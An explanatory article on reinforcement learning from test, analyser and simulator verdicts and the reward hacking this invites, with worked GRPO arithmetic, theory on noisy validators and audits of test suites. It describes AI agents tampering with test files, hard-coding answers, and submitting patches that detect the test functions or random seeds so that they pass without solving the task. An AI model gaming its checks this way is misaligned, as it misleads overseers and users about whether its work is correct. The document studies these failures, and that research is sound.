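# Training generative models on feedback from simulators, static analysers and test suites, and the risk that they learn to satisfy the validator

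## How a validator's verdict becomes a training signal

Computers can check many of the programs, molecules and mechanical designs that generative models now produce. A test suite runs a program and compares its results with the expected ones. A static analyser inspects source code without running it, and a simulator calculates how a design would behave. Since about 2022, developers of language models have increasingly used the results of such checks in training, so that a model produces more of whatever passes. The method is cheap because nobody has to grade the outputs by hand. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), most open reasoning models now rely on it.

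The generator is the model that produces the outputs and learns from the results. A validator is any automatic check whose verdict or score goes back to the generator, and the harness is the code and environment that run the validator and record what it returns. The true objective is what the designers want from an output, and a validator measures only part of it. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, attributes this partly to the designers, because people often cannot state everything they expect from software until a counterexample shows them what they left out. A generator can therefore score better without doing the task better. How strongly training pushes it to do so depends partly on how developers use the verdict.

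### A small function with a bug

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python problems for evaluating code models. Problem 58 asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, each once, in sorted order. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) includes an answer from ChatGPT with an error that is easy to miss. The code finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its return statement then passes the sorted list through a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order.

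The program still passes the original tests, but only by luck. Given [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] it returns 2, 3, and given [4,3,2,8] and [3,2,4] it returns 2, 3, 4. In another test the second list is empty, so there is nothing to sort. The standard Python interpreter stores a small set in a table of eight slots, and a small whole number goes into the slot given by its remainder after division by eight. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 therefore come out in ascending order, but 8 has remainder zero and comes out first. Liu, Xia and colleagues generated many more inputs, including [6,8,1] paired with itself. The program fails on that input because it puts 8 before 1 and 6.

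The original suite tests a handful of pairs of lists, while the true objective covers every pair a user might supply, and perhaps also speed and readable code.

### What tests, analysers and simulators observe

A test checks behaviour on one chosen input. *Learning to Generate Unit Test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2026) defines a test case as a check of partial correctness, and this limitation is why the suite misses the set bug. A suite gives no information about inputs that nobody chose. It also doesn't measure memory use or how easily a colleague could maintain the code, unless someone writes a separate check.

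Static analysers can examine branches of the code that no test would reach, and they find undefined names, mismatched types and known dangerous patterns. But they do not observe what the program computes. An ordinary type checker would accept the buggy function, since a list of whole numbers has the same type whether or not it is in the right order. More elaborate analysis helps only up to a point, because no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour (Rice's theorem, cited in *The Verification Horizon*).

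An analyser's score can serve as a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Automatic Feedback for High-Quality Unit Test Generation* (2024) describes a model that writes unit tests and learns from rewards based on a static quality analyser's score. The developers trained a second model to predict that score, partly because analysis tools fail on incomplete or ungrammatical code. The generator therefore learned from an estimate of the analyser's score, and the score is itself a proxy for quality.

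Simulators can score designs that nobody has built. They compute behaviour from a model of the relevant physics, so whatever the model omits has no effect on the score. For example, a linkage that would jam in metal may turn freely in a simulator without friction. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the reality gap and reward hacking, defined below, as the same problem in different settings. It maps the simulator to a learned reward and the real world to what people want.

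Proof checkers and language models acting as judges also serve as validators, and much of what follows applies to them too.

### Three uses of a verdict

The mildest use of a verdict does not change the generator's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The harness runs a validator while the model is working on a user's problem, then lets the model try again. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) built an early system of this kind at Salesforce, described in *CodeRL*. The generator writes a batch of 200 programs, and the harness runs each on the example tests in the problem statement. If some pass, a second network picks a promising opening section of a passing program, and the generator rewrites the rest. If all fail, the same network picks the programs most likely to be fixable, and a repair model receives them with the error type and the compiler's message. Le and colleagues allowed one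 such round. They warned that a program that passes the example tests may still fail the hidden ones, which tend to include more corner cases.

Simple selection, which means sampling many outputs and keeping one that passes, works in a similar way and can find the validator's rare mistakes. Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem, but one in a hundred of its attempts is a wrong program that the tests accept. A batch of 200 samples will contain at least one such program about 87% of the time, and the harness will give it to the user as the solution. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that selection and prompt revision can exploit the same errors as training. Wahi reports that in one production system, automatically revising a prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's test of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt imitated the judge's favoured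 vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Developers can also save the outputs that pass and fine-tune the generator to imitate them, which is usually called rejection sampling. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this method and several others in a common form. Each update moves the weights in the direction that makes an output more probable, multiplied by a coefficient. In rejection sampling, the coefficient is one for an output that passes and zero for one that fails. Failed outputs therefore have no effect on the weights, and a wrong program that passes counts as much as a right one.

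Reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. The generator makes several attempts at a task, called rollouts, and the harness returns a reward for each. The update then makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less so. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments with a small model on two mathematics benchmarks, training on filtered outputs worked better when they were freshly sampled from the current model than when they were sampled once at the start, and reinforcement learning beat both. This helps explain why reinforcement learning has become the main way to use verdicts. Its stronger signal also includes the validator's mistakes, so it can make wrongly passed attempts more probable and wrongly failed ones less so.

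### A worked example with eight rollouts

The method in that comparison was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Earlier practice relied on an algorithm called PPO, which trains a second network of about the generator's size to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves that cost by comparing each output with others for the same task. Let $\mu$ be the average reward in such a group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. An output with reward $r_i$ then has the advantage

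$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

When the reward comes only at the end, as with a test verdict, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the output receives the same advantage. Training makes those tokens more probable in that context if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. To limit the change, the objective clips the gain from shifting an output's probability too far in one update, and a penalty increases as the generator moves away from a reference copy of itself.

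Suppose the generator writes eight programs for the shared-elements task. Two are correct, one has the set bug, and five fail. With a reward of 1 for passing the original tests and 0 otherwise, the mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each of the three passing programs gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, or about +1.29, and each of the five failures gets about −0.77. Training therefore reinforces every line of the buggy program, including the one with the bug, as strongly as it reinforces the correct programs.

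The same formula gives quite different numbers when the make-up of the group changes:

| Programs that pass, out of eight | Advantage of each passing program | Advantage of each failing program |
|---|---|---|
| Two correct (a better test catches the bug) | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two correct and one buggy | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One buggy, none correct | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight, or none | 0 | 0 |

If the suite had included the input [6,8,1], the buggy program's advantage would have fallen from +1.29 to −0.58, and the correct programs would have received larger advantages. In the mixed group, the buggy program gets the same advantage as the two correct ones, so training makes all three more likely and the failing programs less likely. The third row is more worrying because a lone wrong program that passes gets the largest advantage in the table, on a task that the generator cannot yet solve honestly.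 More generally, Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts".

### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

Training on the results of running code is older than GRPO. Le and colleagues gave a program −1.0 if it did not compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed any test and +1.0 if it passed them all. They then subtracted the reward for the program the model produced by always choosing the most likely next token, so that an imperfect program could still count as progress. A separate critic network learned to predict the outcome and assign credit to individual tokens. With one attempt per problem, the resulting 770-million-parameter model solved 2.69% of the test problems in APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems. A fine-tuned model almost eight times its size solved 1.82%.

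CodeRL trained on programs sampled in advance. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), from Tencent, instead trained online, on new programs generated by the current version of the model. It also drew more information from each run. When the error message pointed to a line, the penalty applied only to that line. Another term rewarded partial success, with a value of −0.3 plus 1.3 times the share of tests passed. Partial credit speeds up learning on hard problems, but it also gives some reward to a wider range of bad programs. If the shared-elements task has three tests, one of them with an empty second list, a function that always returns an empty list passes that test and gets about +0.13 from the partial-credit term, although the separate all-or-nothing term still gives it −0.3.

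*Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a program checks each output and returns a fixed reward if it is correct and zero otherwise. The recipe applied this to roughly 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with checkable constraints. It did not cover code execution. Scores rose on the targeted benchmarks, but the developers also saw over-optimisation. When they weakened the penalty for drifting from the starting model, average scores across all their evaluations usually fell.

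*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the approach famous. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained with GRPO without prior fine-tuning on human examples. The model wrote 16 outputs for each question, and the reward combined correctness with a simple format check. For competition programming, code was correct if it passed a set of predefined test cases. Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The full DeepSeek-R1 added a filtering stage of the kind described above.

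DeepSeek chose rules and tests because it had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It didn't use them for reasoning tasks. For general tasks such as writing, where it had no rule to apply, it used a learned reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use made hacking more likely. Its tests held up better than its learned rewards on mathematics and competition problems, but it had hardly tried them on ordinary software engineering, where each evaluation took too long. This evidence is narrower than the assumption, which Gupta and Joshi note became widespread among researchers, that rewards from rules and tests are hard to game.

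### Wrong verdicts and where they arise

A false positive is a bad output that the validator accepts, like the program with the set bug, and a false negative is a good output that it rejects. If a slow machine had timed out one of the two correct programs in the example, that program would have received −0.58 and the generator would have become slightly less likely to write it again. The false-positive rate is the probability that the validator accepts an output given that the output is bad, and the false-negative rate is the probability that it rejects an output given that the output is good.

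Whether an output counts as bad depends on the true objective. Gupta and Joshi give the example of a correct final answer that rests on flawed reasoning. Accepting it is a true positive if the objective is correct answers, but a false positive if the objective is valid arguments.

For training, it also matters whether the generator can cause an error. If a harness records a pass at random once in a thousand runs, the generator can't learn anything from it. The set bug is different because the error is triggered by a feature of the program that is easy to write. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the generator can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

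Their survey identifies four points where errors enter the loop. The first is the reference, meaning the answer key or the expected outputs. If a task's author computes the expected lists with a faulty solution, the tests reject correct programs and accept those that share the fault. Liu, Xia and colleagues found errors in some of HumanEval's reference solutions. The second is the extraction of the answer. A model usually surrounds its code with explanation, and a harness that takes the first block of code may run a discarded draft. In mathematics, a plain-text comparison may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. The third is the checker itself, which may lack a necessary test input such as [6,8,1].

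If the generator is an agent that can edit the file containing its tests, it can change the verdict without changing the program. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experimental environment that deliberately allows this. The task is a number puzzle, and a model can earn the reward by solving it or by altering the test harness. A separate check of the arithmetic shows which it did.

### Satisfying the validator, reward hacking and specification gaming

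All the methods described so far train the generator to satisfy the validator, which correct programs also do. Reward hacking occurs when the reward used in training rises by means that do not serve the true objective. A single buggy program that passes the validator is a false positive, but the pattern becomes reward hacking when training makes such programs more common and the reward rises as a result.

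Researchers disagree about whether performance on the real task has to get worse for something to count as reward hacking. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, cite a formal definition under which optimising the stand-in reward strictly lowers the expected true reward. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) uses a looser definition for RLVR, in which a model obtains higher rewards without improving at the intended task. Suppose training raises the share of programs that pass with the set bug from one in eight to three in eight, while the share of correct programs stays at two in eight. The average reward rises from 0.375 to 0.625, and only the looser definition covers this case. That definition seems more useful for validators, since a score that rises without any improvement in the task already misleads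 the people who watch it.

Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated goal while missing its intent, whether or not any training is involved. Many papers, including *Countdown-Code*, use the term as a synonym for reward hacking. The two differ when no reward is training the model. If a user asks a coding assistant to get rid of a failing test and the assistant deletes the test, it games the specification even if nobody computes a reward. Wahi's prompt revision, which Wahi calls reward hacking, would fall under specification gaming if reward hacking requires a reward that trains the model.

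There are different ways for a program to pass the tests without solving the task. The function with the set bug is an honest attempt in that nothing in it refers to the tests. Other programs recognise the test inputs and return stored answers. In 2022, Le and colleagues thought that a model given MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each shown in the prompt, might very occasionally hard-code an answer behind an if-statement. An agent with wider access can go further by rewriting the test file, or by finding the published fix on the internet and copying it, as the Qwen team has seen in its own training runs.

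*The Verification Horizon* distinguishes ordinary false positives, which come from gaps in the tests, from reward hacking, the special case in which the agent actively exploits leaked information or tampers with the evaluation. This is narrower than the definition above, under which a gap in the tests is enough once training has begun to reward it. The distinction is still useful because the two problems need largely different remedies. Adding [6,8,1] to the suite catches the set bug and most stored answers, but doesn't stop an agent that can overwrite the suite. Locking the test files and cutting off the network stops that agent but leaves the set bug in place.

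Test-based rewards for software tasks usually depend only on the final state of the code. A program that passes by accident, one that returns stored answers and one that passes because the agent rewrote the test file can therefore all receive a reward of 1, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. Telling them apart requires inspecting the program or the record of how the agent produced it.

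## What theory predicts when the validator makes mistakes

A generator can learn from a validator that errs quite often if the errors are random, and researchers have a fairly complete mathematical account of why. That account does not hold when the same bad output passes every time, which is how test suites usually err.

### Errors that fall at random

Let $r^*$ be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward that the validator returns. Write $\rho^+$ for the false-positive rate and $\rho^-$ for the false-negative rate. A bad output earns a reward of 1 with probability $\rho^+$, and a good output earns it with probability $1-\rho^-$. One formula covers both cases:

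$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect validator and 0 for one that passes good and bad outputs equally often. A negative value means bad outputs pass more often than good ones.

Suppose the validator passes 20% of wrong programs ($\rho^+ = 0.2$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($\rho^- = 0.1$). Wrong programs then receive an average reward of 0.2 and correct ones 0.9, so $J$ is 0.7. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant 0.2 and leaves the difference of 0.7, and then divides by the standard deviation. If a quarter of the programs are correct, the average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. In a large group, correct programs therefore receive an average advantage about 0.7/0.484 = 1.45 higher than wrong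 ones, compared with 2.31 under a perfect validator. Training still favours correct programs, but less strongly.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extended this reasoning to whole training runs. They group the possible answers to a prompt into a few recurring approaches and follow $p$, the total probability of the wrong ones. In the simplest case, with one right approach and one wrong one, $p$ changes at the rate

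$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ settles the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, nothing pushes the generator either way and only the luck of sampling moves it. Below zero, wrong answers take over and accuracy collapses. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes how fast the generator learns but not where it ends up.

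The result requires that the generator sometimes finds a right answer and that training has no penalty for drifting from the reference model. If $p$ is exactly 1, there is no right answer to reinforce. Rad and colleagues show that with the penalty, $p$ settles at an intermediate value that depends on $J$, so a noisier validator does lower the final accuracy.

### How well the prediction holds

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the test verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, with no drift penalty, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of them.

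| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The effect is in the predicted direction in every row, and a $J$ only slightly below zero was enough to destroy the model's ability. The second half of the prediction, that noisy and clean training reach the same end point, remains untested. When the runs stopped, the model trained with the error rates in the worked example was still 2.2 points below the one trained without errors.

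The two rows with $J$ at 0.3 differ because the formula also divides by $\sigma$, which is larger when rewards vary more. When most programs are wrong, rewards vary much more under a validator that passes 70% of the wrong ones than under one that passes none, so the push is weaker. Late in training, the theory predicts the opposite order because errors disappear faster when there are no false negatives, but a model that solves 15% of its problems is far from that stage.

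Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a second test in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP and, with probability $p$ (here the noise rate), inverted every test result in a group of rollouts. This exactly reverses the group's advantages, so the average signal is $J = 1-2p$ times the clean one. The model trained without noise had an average test score of 0.890. Noise of up to 20% lowered the score by less than one point and noise of 30% by about two, but at 40% it fell sharply. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% noise includes a loss of nearly three points.

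In the same experiments, the result depended on how errors were grouped as well as how often they occurred. At 10% noise, inverting the rewards of whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, against 0.900 for clean training. Inverting individual rollouts at the same rate gave 0.864, though from only two runs. Each program has the same expected reward in both cases, but group-level noise either keeps or reverses the ranking of programs within a group, while separate flips scramble it.

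Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a Qwen model scored 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% without noise. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In another set of experiments, which used a drift penalty and a fixed training budget, losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. The sign of $J$ is therefore a good guide to the direction of learning under random noise, but the formula does not give a safe error rate.

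### Errors that depend on the output

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random from systematic validator errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the task and output, such as a keyword or a nearly correct number. The rates of random errors stay constant during training, but the rates of systematic errors can change because the generator may learn to produce or avoid the property that triggers them.

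The set bug causes a systematic error. A program that contains it passes the original HumanEval tests on every run, so repeated runs never average the error out. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls such a false positive "a standing reward for a specific wrong program on a specific task". Plesner and colleagues state that their controlled noise does not model persistent blind spots, so the reassurance in their title does not apply here.

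The formula for the expected reward still holds as an average over wrong programs, but the average can hide a wrong program that always passes. Suppose that on the shared-elements task a generator writes the buggy program 15% of the time, each of two correct programs 10% of the time, and wrong programs that fail the remaining 65% of the time. Wrong programs make up 80% of the output, and the buggy program is the only one of them that passes, so the false-positive rate is 0.15/0.80, or about 0.19, and $J$ is about 0.81. This is better than the 0.7 in the earlier example, and if the errors were random we would expect the correct programs to take over.

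The buggy program, however, receives the same reward as the correct ones. Rad and colleagues found that when several approaches are rewarded, the one with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others, because the generator samples it more often and training therefore reinforces it more often. If we apply their equations to all the programs that pass, rather than only the correct ones, the buggy program displaces the correct ones. The pass rate on this task rises from 35% to 100%, while the share of correct programs falls from 20% to zero.

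This calculation treats the task in isolation, but a real generator uses the same weights for thousands of tasks, and training on the others may favour the correct programs. In 400-step runs with small models and a real test suite, Zhang found no growth in the share of rewarded false positives. The example therefore shows a possible effect of a persistent error at a high $J$, not necessarily the typical one.

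### Why resampling does not help

Selection has a similar limit even though it leaves the weights alone. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are correct and all of them pass, while 5% of the wrong ones also pass. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.10}{0.145} \approx 0.69.$$

This validator has a $J$ of 0.95, yet 31% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. Resampling until an output passes takes about seven attempts on average. A larger sampling budget makes it more likely that some output will pass, but it doesn't make the accepted output more likely to be correct. The error rate among accepted outputs also depends heavily on how often the generator is correct. If only 1% of its outputs were correct, the same validator would accept about five wrong outputs for every correct one.

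In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on real programs. They sampled at least 200 solutions to each HumanEval problem from models of different strength, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them again with the much larger suite that Liu, Xia and colleagues had built. The weaker a model was, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. Some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling. When Stroebl and colleagues assigned a penalty to each wrong program that was accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

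The same arithmetic applies to rejection sampling, where the accepted outputs become training data. Suppose fine-tuning made the generator reproduce its accepted outputs exactly, in the same proportions, and the developers then repeated the process. With random errors, only 5% of the wrong outputs would pass the second time, and the share of correct outputs would rise from 69% to about 98%. With persistent errors, every wrong output that passed once would pass again, so the generator would stay at 69% correct with a perfect pass rate, however many rounds followed.

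### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when increasing a proxy reward, such as a validator's score, can never reduce the true reward. It compares policies, which are rules that assign probabilities to actions. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher expected proxy reward and the other has the higher expected true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

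They illustrate this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values cleaning each of three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only some of them. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot with a higher score never leaves fewer rooms clean. If the proxy counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms clean.

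This definition is very demanding. The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers any set of policies that leaves room for small adjustments of the probabilities in every direction. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. Expected reward is a sum weighted by probabilities, so shifting a little probability from one action to another changes the expected value of both rewards by fixed amounts. Unless these changes are in the same proportion for all such shifts, some combination of shifts will raise one expected reward and lower the other.

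The shared-elements task shows why probabilities matter. Suppose the generator can write only three programs: a correct one, one with the set bug, and one that fails the tests. If it must always write the same program, the original suite is an unhackable proxy, because it never gives a worse program a strictly higher score than a better one. Now suppose the generator can vary which program it writes. A policy that writes the correct program half the time and the failing one otherwise has a pass rate of 50%. A policy that writes the buggy program 60% of the time and the failing one otherwise has a pass rate of 60%. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the reward but reduces the share of correct programs from 50% to zero.

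The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The requirement about small adjustments is harder for language models to meet. A network has far fewer weights than there are possible programs, so it cannot adjust every program's probability independently, and the theorem does not strictly apply to the policies that one network can represent. The theorem also shows only that policies that reverse the ranking exist. Training may never go near them, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

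Their second theorem shows, however, that for any finite set of policies there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem by excluding a degenerate case, in which the policies' patterns of behaviour all lie on a single line. The paper also extends the main result to simulators in which the reward is right but the physics is wrong. Such a simulator is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from reality. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable for any simulator whose ranking differs from the real one. On small sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable reward do not guarantee an unexploitable simulator. The paper does derive a limit on how far ahead a policy can plan before the simulator's errors may cause a ranking reversal larger than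 a chosen size.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives another definition of reward hacking, under which a policy optimised for the proxy must actually earn less true reward than the policy that training started from. By this standard, a generator that drops from 20% to 0% correct has hacked its reward, while one that rises from 10% but stalls at 69% has not.

### The curve for learned rewards

Before programmed validators became popular, most research on this problem concerned reward models, networks that learn to predict which outputs people prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model, so they could measure the true reward as often as they liked. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels, optimised a generator against each proxy, and tracked the gold score.

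The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning, the curve fits the form

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and of its training data. The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, and beyond that point further optimisation makes the outputs worse. Larger proxies changed the constants smoothly, so the gold score was predictable. A penalty on drift did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the start. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same form fits methods that train directly on preference data with no separate reward model.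 *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work varied the amount of preference data but did not identify an explicit law for its effect.

Learned reward models and test suites both score some bad outputs highly because of properties that a generator can learn to produce. However, a learned score can usually keep rising, whereas once every program in a group passes its tests, all the advantages are zero and the task stops influencing the generator. The curve that Gao and colleagues found is therefore a warning for programmed validators, but there is no good reason to expect the same shape.

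A language model acting as judge is a closer match. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward from the judge kept rising while the generator's score on the real tests peaked at 0.704 and then declined. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the generator reached 0.871. Each result comes from a single run, and the experiment does not show how the smaller judge went wrong.

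### Are programmed checks immune?

Some researchers have argued that programmed validators avoid the problem altogether, a claim Gupta and Joshi attribute to two sources. The paper on PRIME, a method that rewards individual reasoning steps, calls exact answer matching unhackable. In a survey, Srivastava and Aggarwal describe RLVR as effectively eliminating reward hacking, on the grounds that a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker.

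A compiler has no learned bias toward confident phrasing, and a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the formal statement it is given. Stroebl and colleagues accordingly treat proof checkers as free of false positives. If the true objective is a matching final answer and the answer key is right, exact matching ranks all policies in the same order as the objective does. This is the only non-trivial case in which the theorem of Skalse and colleagues allows a proxy reward to be unhackable.

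Designers usually want more than the check covers. The program with the set bug legitimately passes both the compiler and the original tests. Exact matching likewise accepts right answers that rest on faulty reasoning, and a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that programmed checks leave the generator fewer errors to find than a learned judge does, though how many they leave depends on the particular suite.

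### No theory of exploitable errors

Gupta and Joshi regard the lack of theory as the largest gap in the field. There is no analysis of exploitable false positives under GRPO comparable to the one by Rad and colleagues. Their equation allows $J$ to change during training, but we have to supply the changes, which are what we would like to predict when errors are exploitable. In the example with the common buggy program, $J$ starts at 0.81 and falls to zero as the failing programs disappear, so measuring it before training would not have revealed the problem.

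Egashira and colleagues come closest to a forecast with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of outputs containing a suspected trigger when a perfect validator scores them. In their experiments with injected errors, frequent triggers led to collapse if this average was negative and more often to a plateau if it was positive. The method doesn't predict how fast or how far accuracy will fall, and it requires a perfect validator and a trigger that somebody has already thought of. The effects of triggers that the generator doesn't yet produce are even harder to predict. In the equations of Rad and colleagues, an approach with zero initial probability stays at zero, but a network that trains on many tasks can learn a trick on one task and carry it to another.

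## Audits of test suites and proof checkers before training

The formulas for $J$ use the validator's error rates, and the easiest way to estimate these is to audit the validator before training starts. The auditor collects a fixed set of outputs and compares the validator's verdict on each with a more reliable one. The more reliable verdict may come from a person, from a much larger test suite, or from knowing how somebody constructed the output. The auditor then estimates the two error rates from the disagreements.

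*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports a small audit that measured both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, whereas most audits measure only one. A language model had written programs that check proposed counterexamples to statements in algebra. An author with graduate training in the field independently judged 177 proposals and found 101 valid and 76 invalid. The programs had rejected 2 of the valid proposals and accepted 2 of the invalid ones, which puts $J$ at about 0.95 if the sample has the usual mix of accepted and rejected proposals.

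### More tests for the same programs

Liu, Xia and colleagues, who reported the set bug, built EvalPlus in 2023 to look for similar errors across HumanEval. For each problem, ChatGPT generated about 30 inputs from a reference solution. The tool then made about 1,000 more by changing these slightly, such as by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. A program passed if its output matched the reference solution's on every input. The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1, and GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that passed the original tests therefore failed the larger suite.

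The choice of test inputs mattered more than their number. A reduced suite of about 16 tests per problem, chosen partly for catching other models' wrong programs, still lowered GPT-4's score to 78.0%.

A failed test is more reliable evidence than a pass, but it can also be wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, equal to 11% of the problems. One function for checking dates rejected 31 December 1999 because it lacked a pair of brackets, and no original test exposed the mistake. Liu, Xia and colleagues rewrote all the solutions before relying on them. Gupta and Joshi report that only about half of the MBPP programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones proved wrong on inspection.

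### Searching for wrong patches that pass

Larger software tasks come from public code repositories. Each has a snapshot of the code, a description of a problem (the issue), and tests from the developers' own fix. The generator submits a patch (a set of changes to the code). Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that the people who assemble such tasks usually check only that the developers' fix passes the tests and the unchanged code fails them. A wrong patch could therefore also pass.

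*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) looked for patches that pass the tests without solving the problem in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for OpenAI. Rajan gave a language model the issue, the tests and the beginning of the developers' fix, and had it propose such patches. Rajan then ran them and compared each passing patch with the developers' fix, first as text and then by running both on new inputs. Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the fix on 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%). One of these patches checked which function had called it and applied the fix only for the two test functions. A newer model, Sonnet 5.5, succeeded on an average of 57.8% of tasks over three runs. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, a wrong patch passed the tests on between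 2 and 4 of 16 usable tasks.

These rates depend on what counts as wrong, since a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. If we count only differences on inputs that the issue describes, the two rates for SWE-bench Verified fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. The rates also depend on what the searching model is given. Without the excerpt from the developers' fix, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of tasks, and 28 of its 91 passing patches were that fix. The first version of the study did not check for this, so it counted three tasks as vulnerable when only the correct fix had passed. It reported a rate of 28.6%, which Gupta and Joshi still cite as 28.5%.

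A deliberate search measures how much the tests permit, but an ordinary generator will exploit less than that, so Rajan also examined 873 patches from the data used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. Its developers had kept each patch because it passed its tests. On inputs that the issue describes, 19.4% of the patches behaved differently from the correct fix. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of all 873 patches to be wrong, including one that detected the tests' random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. No person checked the verdicts, but a second model's review gave a range of 6.4% to 10.5%.

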